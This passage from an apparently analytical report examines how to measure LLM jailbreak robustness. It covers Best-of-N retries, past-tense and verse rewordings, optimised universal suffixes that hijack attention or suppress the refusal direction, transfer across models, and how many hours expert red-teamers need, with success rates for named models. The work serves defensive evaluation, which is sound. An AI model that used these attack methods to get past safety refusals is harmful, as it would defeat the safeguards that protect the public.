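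If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the attack success rate would climb much faster than this. Growth is slow because the easy requests succeed within a few tries, leaving the later tries for the hard ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the curve from this variation. If the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, then after a large number of tries $N$, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero.

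The exact law is in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent drifts as $N$ grows, which rules out a pure power law. Biroli instead fits five parameters that separate differences between requests, between variations of a request and between repeated answers to one variation. For five small open models, a fit on at most 100 variations predicted the success rate at 10,000. Most of these experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do. However, a check with scrambled characters showed the same structure. Both accounts imply that a developer can estimate from a modest test what a persistent attacker would achieve.

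### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

Even without attackers, a product that answers millions of questions will receive prompts far more unusual than any in its safety tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of these prompts from a small sample.

Their method starts by measuring how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output, even if it never has. This "elicitation probability" is the same quantity as $p(x)$. They convert each probability $p$ into a score:

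$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

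$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

With 1,000 test queries, a developer can observe the one-in-a-thousand query directly. The line gives an estimate for the one-in-a-hundred-thousand query.

To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

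Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, which isn't true if an attacker studies the model's refusals and adjusts to them.

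### A rare failure may not be an isolated one

Suppose 100,000 people each send a different query of the same kind, and each query has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. At least one person will almost certainly get one. If the developer then repeats that person's query 300 times, there is a 97% chance that every answer will be a refusal. The developer may close the report as a fluke, even though queries of this kind will still get a harmful answer about once in every 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their own data, where the overall risk could be high even though no single query had a high probability of getting a harmful answer.

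A failure that doesn't recur on the same prompt can still be part of a systemic weakness if similar queries fail well above the background rate. If similar queries fail one time in 10,000 and other queries the model should refuse fail one time in a million, that is a hundred times the background rate. If the model fails one time in 10,000 on everything it should refuse, the developer may still want to lower the rate everywhere, but studying that query won't help.

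To compare Best-of-N with plain repetition, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. On three leading models, 500 random variations succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as repetition did. The particular strings that succeeded look like accidents, because they mostly fail when sent again and neither the researchers nor the models could find anything that set them apart from the unsuccessful ones. But some requests were consistently harder than others, and the order of difficulty was similar on most of the models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The lasting weakness is that scrambled text makes the models less likely to refuse, more so for some requests than for others, and any particular scramble is one random example of that effect.

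Eventual success, on the other hand, is poor evidence of a weakness. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack might eventually succeed on any request. If so, it would succeed on weak and strong spots alike, though they can be told apart by the number of tries it took.

### Making rewordings that keep the meaning

A paraphrase is supposed to change the words of a request but keep its meaning, which is harder to guarantee than with scrambled letters, which keep the same words. Testers usually have another language model write the paraphrases from an instruction and a few examples, and run it at a high temperature so that the versions differ.

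A bad paraphrase can make a weakness look more or less widespread than it is. If it makes the request vaguer, the model may give a harmless answer that a careless judge counts as a failure. If it garbles the request, the model may refuse or answer something else, and a real weakness will look isolated. A tester can guard against the first problem by having the judge compare each answer with the original request. To detect the second, it helps to reword a harmless request in the same way and check whether the model still answers it correctly.

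Checking a reworded prompt is easiest in mathematics, where the answer is known. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and set conditions that kept the answers sensible. They read ten versions of each template by hand. They then reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, in case the question was at fault. Harmful requests have no answer key, so people or a second model must compare the meanings, and they can disagree.

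### Count rewordings, not samples

If two prompts each fail nine times in ten, repeating them can't tell them apart. A developer can write 20 rewordings of each and collect ten answers to every rewording, which makes 200 answers per prompt.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 9 of 10 failed | 9 of 10 failed |
| Failures over all rewordings | 4 of 200 | 118 of 200 |
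| Rewordings with at least one failure | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The first prompt's rewordings failed in four of 200 tries, or 2%, but all four failures came from one rewording. If every answer had the same 2% chance of being harmful, four failures would all land on the same rewording only about once in 15,000 such tests. Answers to the same rewording tend to pass or fail together, so the 2% rate is based on a sample of 20 rewordings rather than 200 independent tries.

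Counted that way, one rewording in 20 failed, and the 95% interval for the share of all such rewordings that can fail runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The first failure is probably isolated, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 196 refusals makes it look. The one rewording that failed four times in ten is also worth examining, because it may contain a phrase from the original that the other 19 lack. For the second prompt, 17 of 20 rewordings failed, which gives an interval of 62% to 97%, so most ways of wording that request get past the model.

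The same point decides how to spend a limited number of tries. With $k$ rewordings and $m$ answers to each, the standard error of the average failure rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the failure rates of different rewordings, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between answers to the same rewording. Collecting more answers per rewording shrinks only the second term. If the failure rates of the second prompt's rewordings have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the estimate of 59% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Collecting 1,000 answers to each rewording instead of ten reduces the margin only to 13 points. Spreading the original 200 answers over 200 rewordings, with one answer each, reduces it to 7 points.

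Biroli builds the same two levels into a formula. The probability that variation $a$ of request $b$ gets a harmful answer is

$$p_{b,a} = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T}\right)$$

where $\alpha_b$ is the request's basic resistance, $\eta_{b,a}$ is an extra barrier that each variation draws at random, and $T$ is the temperature. Asking again with the same wording means facing the same barrier again. A new wording draws a new one, which may be much lower.

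### Requests in the past tense and in verse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that a simple rewording can get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests into a question about how people did the thing in the past, and write 20 versions of each question. With GPT-4o, the direct requests succeeded 1% of the time. A single past-tense version succeeded for 57% of the requests, and at least one of the 20 versions succeeded for 88%, as judged by GPT-4. Two other judges put the 88% figure at 65% and 73%, so the size of the effect depends on the judge, but the effect is clear with all three.

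If every request had a 57% chance of succeeding on each try, practically all of them would have succeeded within 20 tries. Only 88% did, so the weakness must affect some requests much more than others. Requests about hacking and fraud nearly always succeeded on most of the models, while requests for harassment or sexual content succeeded less often, perhaps because they contain words that make them easier to recognize as harmful.

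A question about the past differs in meaning from a request for instructions, and a history teacher could reasonably ask it. The judges therefore compared the answers with the original requests. The future tense changes the meaning about as much but worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense had reached 53%. So the effect doesn't come from just any change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples in training may have contained few questions about the past, or that models treat history as harmless.

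They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50, to see whether training could remove the weakness. They mixed these refusals with ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of borderline but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
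| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack also stopped working on requests that were not used in the training, so the failures probably had a common cause. This is good but imperfect evidence for the fourth condition in the definition of a weakness, because that condition also requires most other behaviour to stay the same, and training that eliminated the failures also made the model refuse at least a fifth of the harmless borderline requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve this tradeoff.

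A second layer of safeguards didn't necessarily help. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so they had the same weakness as the models.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues changed the style of the request instead of the tense. They had a model rewrite 1,200 harmful prompts as verse, using five of their own poems as examples of style, and sent both versions to 25 models. On average, the prose versions got harmful answers 8% of the time and the verse versions 43%. The rate rose in all 12 categories of harm, by 25 to 45 percentage points.

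"Universal" here means that verse works across models and subjects, but its effect varied widely. Changing prose to verse raised the success rate from 10% to 72% on DeepSeek's models, from 2% to 9% on OpenAI's and from 2% to 5% on Anthropic's. On one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, verse did slightly worse than prose. A developer therefore can't assume that the 43% average applies to its own model.

The study sent each prompt only once, so its results don't show which individual poems work reliably. For the reason given above, 1,200 different prompts with one answer each give a much better estimate of the average than 120 prompts with ten answers each. A more serious limit is that a single model rewrote all the prompts as verse, using one set of instructions. The check on meaning was also loose. It removed poems that no longer fit their original category of harm, fewer than 1% of the total, but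 a poem could pass while asking for something vaguer than the original prompt.

### When the scoring makes a model look fragile

With ordinary errors too, a change in wording may have changed the model's answer or only its score. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of their 100 problems by changing the names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Each model's score varied between versions, with a gap between best and worst of over 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers took this as a sign that the models match patterns from their training and don't really reason.

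Careless slips could produce a gap of 12 to 15 points just as well as a particular difficulty with certain names or numbers. A model that slips at random on a fifth of all problems will average 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of four points. Over 50 sets of problems, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The gap therefore shows only that the models make mistakes on some versions and not on others. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog-post tutorial from the machine-learning conference ICLR, warns that many evaluations lack the statistics to support their conclusions.

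Another experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They added a sentence that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a counting problem was rather small. Many models subtracted the small fruit. Accuracy fell on every model, by up to 65 percentage points, and stayed low for some even after they saw eight solved versions of the same problem. Anyone could describe this weakness and test for it on new problems. It has since shrunk: *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used the same 100 problems in 2026, and only the weakest of its four models, GPT-4o-mini, collapsed when the problems contained distractions.

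Some apparent fragility comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the questions from six standard tests in 12 wordings. On one multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when scored by the probabilities it gave to the listed options. When a language model read the full answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The wording had mostly changed how Gemma 2 expressed its answers, and the rigid scoring had counted those changes as errors.

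A steady average can still hide individual answers that change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings, and on the hardest science test only 52% did. Gains and losses on the other questions cancelled out in the total. Prompt sensitivity is therefore largely an artefact when comparing two models, but when a single answer is wrong, it is still quite likely that another wording would have given a right one.

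Language models used as judges can also be inconsistent. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge's scores shift with trivial changes to its instructions, such as the order of the listed grades. A developer who rewords the prompts should at least keep the judge's instructions fixed.

### Fragile strings and broad weaknesses

Paraphrase tests can make a broad weakness look like an isolated failure when the prompt contains an optimised suffix. As with glitch tokens, a small change can make the failure disappear, and the string usually has no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. But if repeated runs of the search program keep finding new strings that work, the model has a broad weakness, and each string is only one way to trigger it.

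A paraphrase test varies the wrong thing here, because a suffix works through its exact wording, whereas the trick in a role-play prompt survives rewording. The developer can keep the suffix unchanged and reword the request in front of it, which shows how much the suffix depends on that request. To test for the wider weakness, the developer has to run the search again from scratch and count how often it succeeds. Each new search then takes the place of a rewording in the table above, and 1,000 repeats of one suffix count as a single search.

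Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results show how misleading it can be to test a model with an old attack string. According to one of the paper's judges, suffixes that other researchers had made for an open model, Vicuna, worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with GPT-4o. By the same judge, past-tense questions worked on 47% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's refusals were no sturdier in general, although the suffix results alone would have made it look much safer. Those results also couldn't show whether a search aimed at GPT-4o itself would have found new suffixes that worked.

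## Attacks that work on many requests

To find out whether an attack works on other requests, a tester keeps the attack the same and changes the request. Rewording a prompt can't show this.

Researchers call the result universality. Take a fixed attack $\mathcal{T}$, such as one particular suffix or one particular story, and a list $R$ of harmful requests that nobody used to make or choose the attack. Its universality is the share of those requests on which it succeeds:

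$$U(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} s(\mathcal{T}(r))$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the model's answer fulfils request $r$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the developer puts 100 new burglary requests into the novel from the alarm report, and 60 get harmful answers, the novel's universality on that list is 60%.

That figure means little without two others. If the model also answers 50 of the 100 requests without the novel, the novel adds only ten percentage points. An attack that works on 60% of burglary requests may also work on almost no requests about chemical weapons, so a universality figure applies only to the list of requests tested. The attack also has to stay the same throughout, because a person who writes a new story for each request is partly measuring their own skill. Bisconti and colleagues used the term more loosely when they called verse a universal jailbreak, since their program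 wrote a new poem for every prompt.

### From photographs to suffixes

The idea of a single attack that works on many inputs comes from image recognition. Researchers already knew how to fool a classifier by tailoring a change to one photograph. In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns, almost invisible to people, that made an image classifier mislabel most of the photographs they were added to. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues found short strings of tokens that pushed the language models of the time towards a chosen output when added to many different inputs. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used a similar search against chatbots that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Their attack, GCG, is the basis of many later suffix attacks.

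The search program doesn't look for harmful answers directly. As Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, explain, it looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun that way often carries on. Suppose there are $n$ requests, and $a_i$ is an agreeing first phrase for request $r_i$. The program then looks for a suffix $s$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

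$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid r_i, s)$$

$P(a_i \mid r_i, s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the agreeing phrase after reading the request and the suffix. The logarithm heavily penalises a suffix that does badly on any request. If the agreeing phrase has a probability of 50% for nine requests and 0.01% for a tenth, the tenth adds more to the sum than the other nine together. The program therefore favours suffixes that work on all ten. A search over ten requests takes about as much computation as ten separate searches.

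With only one request in the sum, nothing in the formula rewards a suffix for working on any other. Many suffixes do so anyway.

### Suffixes made for a single request

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the search 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each time looking for a suffix that worked on a single request. They then added each suffix to 741 harmful requests, which made nearly 900,000 prompts, and had a classifier grade the answers. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

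Most of the searches produced suffixes that worked well beyond the request they were made for, which suggests that a single suffix working on half of all requests was not a fluke. How well suffixes work on other requests varies a lot between models. In a smaller experiment with ten requests and three repetitions, suffixes made for one request worked on an average of 35% of the test requests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11% on Gemma 2 and 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen may have answered some of those requests without any suffix, but the search was clearly less effective on Llama 3.1.

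### How a suffix takes over

A chatbot's software surrounds each message with a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model reads these tokens just before it starts to answer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers can switch it off between any two stretches of text.

Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to one later stretch of text at a time in 1,000 successful attacks. When they blocked the path from the suffix to the marker tokens, nearly every attack failed. Blocking the other paths only occasionally made a difference.

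The suffix might use that path only to make the model open with an agreeing phrase, which is what the search was designed to produce. To test this, the researchers began the answer with that phrase themselves and blocked the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffix must do more than supply the opening words.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one attack succeeded and the other failed. They copied what attention had delivered to the marker tokens in the successful attack into the failed one. In most pairs, the failed attack then succeeded.

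To measure how much of this information comes from the suffix, they used a dominance score. If $y$ is everything that attention adds to the last marker token in one layer of the model, and $y_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix, then

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\langle y_{\text{suffix}},\, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Optimised suffixes scored more than one and a half times as high as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten instruction to cooperate. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the total score and the request for almost none, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

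Suffixes that hijack more strongly also tend to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The link remained when hijacking was measured only on prompts the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. However, a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the rankings.

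To test whether hijacking causes universality or is only correlated with it, the researchers changed the search to reward hijacking. The average universality of suffixes made for one request rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. Stronger hijacking therefore probably makes a suffix work on more requests, though it made little difference on Qwen2.5.

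Finally, they tried to weaken the suffix's effect. While the model read the prompt, they found the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the marker tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. This requires no retraining and no knowledge of which part of the prompt is the suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change on a general knowledge test |
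|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

The quality of ordinary answers fell by at most 2.2 points on another test. This comes close to meeting the fourth condition in the definition of a weakness, because one small change removed most of the failures and left most other behaviour unchanged. The past-tense training met that condition less well, because it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. But the suffixes in the test came from searches on the unprotected models, and a search against the protected model might find suffixes that work in another way.

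### The refusal direction

One can picture a model's activations at any point as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful and harmless requests tend to lie apart along one particular direction in this space. To find it, researchers average the activations over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

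The refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that partly controls whether the model refuses a request. When researchers add it to the activations, the model refuses harmless requests, and when they subtract it, the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful ones. An attack that could suppress this direction would therefore not need to be about any particular subject.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether this explains why a suffix made for one request works on others. For each of four open models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, 10,000 in all, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each of the 990,000 combinations per model, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activations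 away from refusal. If a request scores 10 along the refusal direction on its own and 4 with the suffix, the push is 6.

The strength of a suffix's push predicted its success on all four models. When the push was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of success were between 3.6 times (Llama 3.2) and 35 times (Llama 2) as high. Whether a suffix made for one question, such as how to forge a prescription, worked on another depended very little on how similar the questions were in meaning. Similarity explained between 0% and 5% of the variation in success, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

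As with hijacking, some evidence suggests that the link is causal. When Ball and colleagues rewarded a strong push during the search on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell to about 1% at the strongest settings. The effect is small, and more push evidently doesn't always help, perhaps because the search then gives too little weight to the agreeing phrase.

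The two studies probably describe different stages of the same process. If the suffix displaces information about the request from the marker tokens, the activations there will contain few signs of a harmful request, and the model will be less likely to refuse. The model can still answer the request because each word of the answer can draw on it directly, without going through the marker tokens.

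### What success on many requests shows

If one fixed string gets a model to answer questions about burglary, poisons and tax fraud, the obvious inference is that it exploits something all the requests share, such as the way the model decides whether to refuse, rather than a gap in what the model learned about burglary. The suffix studies support this inference, since they found shared mechanisms of roughly the right kind inside the models.

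Taken literally, though, the inference is too strong, because an attack's success depends partly on the request. If it didn't, a string that works at all should work about equally well on every request. Even the best of Ben-Tov and colleagues' 1,200 suffixes failed on at least 40% of requests, and Ball and colleagues found that some requests were much easier to get answered than others, whatever the suffix.

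Suppose each request has its own resistance, as in Biroli's formula for repeated attempts, and each suffix has its own strength. An attack succeeds when the strength exceeds the resistance. All suffixes then work by the same mechanism, but a weak one works only on easy requests, while a strong one works on most. This would explain why, in an odd result from Ball and colleagues, some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. The search may have started from a hard request and produced a suffix strong enough only for easier ones.

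The activations partly support this. Ball and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2, requests further along the refusal direction were harder to get answered, after accounting for how far the suffix shifted the activations. They found no clear effect on Llama 3.2. Together, their measurements explained between 50% and 69% of the variation in attack success on the first three models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

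A developer can also look for a shared mechanism without examining the model's internals. Suppose one suffix works on 20% of requests and another on 50%. If both rely on the same mechanism, the second should work on most of the requests that the first works on. If instead one works on nearly all the chemistry questions and the other on nearly all the fraud questions, they probably exploit gaps in particular subjects, even though each has fairly high universality across the whole list.

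A list of test requests can make an attack look more general than it is if many of the requests cover the same subject. Fifty versions of one question about explosives will tend to succeed or fail together, so a suffix that happens to suit that question would count as fifty successes, though it works on only one subject. Testers should therefore count subjects as well as requests, for the same reason that they should count rewordings of a prompt rather than samples.

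All the models in these suffix studies are small and open, with between one and 13 billion weights, and several are years old. Researchers outside a company can't measure attention or activations in a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can check whether a jailbreak of Claude or GPT works by hijacking. Universal attacks can also work on large models. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports that one unchanged attack string works on many different requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large open model. FAR.AI adds that the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

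### Universal jailbreaks found by expert testers

People write most of the universal jailbreaks that worry developers today. Companies and governments employ experts, called red-teamers, to attack a system and report which attacks succeed. Red-teamers usually combine several tricks in ordinary language, and they can adjust their attacks after each refusal.

These testers use "universal" in a more practical sense than the share of requests an attack works on. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many interactions with the model, rather than just get one toxic remark. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 uses the word for jailbreaks that work across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. The two meanings overlap because a person planning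 to break into a company's network has to ask for many different things, and will soon get stuck if the jailbreak works on only a third of them.

OpenAI says it worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time on each turn, the chance that it succeeds 50 times in a row is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At 99% per turn, it is 61%. OpenAI says the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak, but that holds only if one refusal ruins the whole operation, for example by getting the account banned. An attacker who can retry after a refusal needs an average of about 56 attempts to get through 50 turns at the 90% rate. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the company notices refusals and acts on them.

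It also matters whether the model remains useful under the attack. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10% of the tasks, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The stronger safeguards therefore stopped an attack that worked on the underlying model, though other attacks might still get past them.

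### Hours of expert work

A persistent tester will probably find a universal jailbreak. Davies says the institute has succeeded against every model it has tried to break, and OpenAI expects universal jailbreaks to exist for any model. It is therefore more useful to ask how much work it takes to find one than whether one exists, and the institute uses hours as a rough measure.

| System and subject | Time the institute needed |
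|---|---|
| The older of two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes |
| The newer of the two | Over 7 hours |
| One model, biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | Often "within hours" |

The first four rows come from Davies, who doesn't name the models. The GPT-5.5 result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The attack on GPT-5.5 got forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn sessions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured. With GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch. OpenAI worked to block the specific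 attacks, and the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

The jump from ten minutes to seven hours shows real progress. The testers broke the older model with a known public attack but had to develop a new one for the newer model. Davies attributes the progress to deliberate work on safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition, the models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attack, according to FAR.AI's summary of Davies' talk. The difference between subjects on a single model also suggests deliberate work, since biology took five hours to break and other subjects took ten minutes. A general tendency to refuse should not make biology thirty times as hard as everything else. The company had evidently added protection for biology in particular, so an attack that works across other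 subjects may fail on biology.

Smaller differences in the table mean very little. If the chance of finding a jailbreak were the same in every hour, one success after six hours would be compatible with an average search time of anywhere from 1.6 to about 237 hours. Experts don't search at random, but a single search time is still weak evidence of the average. The testers also learn from each system they attack, so a jailbreak that took six hours to find in 2026 may have been harder to find than one that took six hours a year earlier.

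The hours also don't measure what an outsider would need. When testing GPT-5.5's successor, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that checks the answers, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. In earlier work on biology, OpenAI also gave the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed and switched off parts of the system so that testers could attack the rest separately. Outside attackers have none of this help, but they can spend months, and only one of them has to succeed.

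OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the GPT-5.6 family, including over longer sessions. The refusal rates quoted earlier support this, but they are averages over a fixed set of tests. A model could refuse nearly every request in those tests and still be jailbroken by a single new attack that works on everything. Comparing the two models on this point requires knowing how long experts took to find such an attack on each.

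### Four models under the same attacks

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues gave four leading models the same set of attacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and follow-up questions, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The test covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls such an attack a "reusable key".

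| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Running every attack on every request would have been impractical, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks first. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a subject, then on at least 12 of 24 others, before they tried it on all 72. The screening should have lost few good attacks, because one that works on 75% of requests passes the first stage about 97% of the time.

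The expert's results are the most informative about the kind of weakness involved. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 hand-built attacks (77%) were universal in at least one subject. The expert had divided the 500 about evenly among 23 basic ways of presenting the request, so the 385 must involve at least 18 of the 23. Blocking one story or format would have stopped only a small part of them. But the attacks share most of their parts, so they don't represent 385 separate weaknesses. The random attacks and the expert's attacks also tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and subject, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't find new ones.

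Most of the random attacks that passed were universal in only one of the five subjects, while the expert's attacks more often worked in three or more. A comparison with the older Grok 4.3 shows how much a weakness can depend on the subject. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but in the other four subjects Grok 4.5 did the same or worse.

Some of these counts may be too low. When people checked 600 answers, the automated judges had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, one that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The spread can't have been quite even, since the ten attacks on Grok 4.3 would then probably not have passed. Still, there could be attacks that worked on most of the biology requests to Grok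 4.5, even though its count is zero. The judges wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks, so the high counts for Grok and Gemini are unlikely to be false alarms.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need even more careful interpretation. By the rule of thumb for clean runs, no success in 1,000 random attacks still allows a true rate of about 0.3%. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks even though the sample contained none. The $14,000 estimate is therefore a lower limit on the cost of finding one by the same method.

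A more capable attacker would change their attacks in response to the model's refusals. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks because running adaptive ones on every model and request would have been too expensive. The AI Security Institute's testers could adapt their attacks and see what the classifiers had flagged. They found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of their tests on GPT-5.6, the same family of models on which 1,500 fixed attacks had produced none.

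## What it means when an attack works on other models

Suppose a tester sends the novel from the alarm report, unchanged, to a rival company's model, and that model also explains how to disable the alarm. The attack has transferred, meaning that it works on a model for which nobody made it. Many people would conclude that the original failure was no fluke. Their argument has four steps:

1. Someone made the attack for model A and not for model B.
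2. The attack works on B.
3. So A and B share something that the attack exploits.
4. So the failure on A was not an accident of one prompt.

When a prompt that worked on model A also works on model B, that is good evidence that its success wasn't just luck. Testers report a prompt because it worked on A, so its record there may be partly luck, but nobody chose it for its record on B. If its true success rate is only 1% on every model, it has a 1% chance of working on B at the first try. But a tester who tries it once on each of 15 other models has a 14% chance of at least one success, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many models the tester tried.

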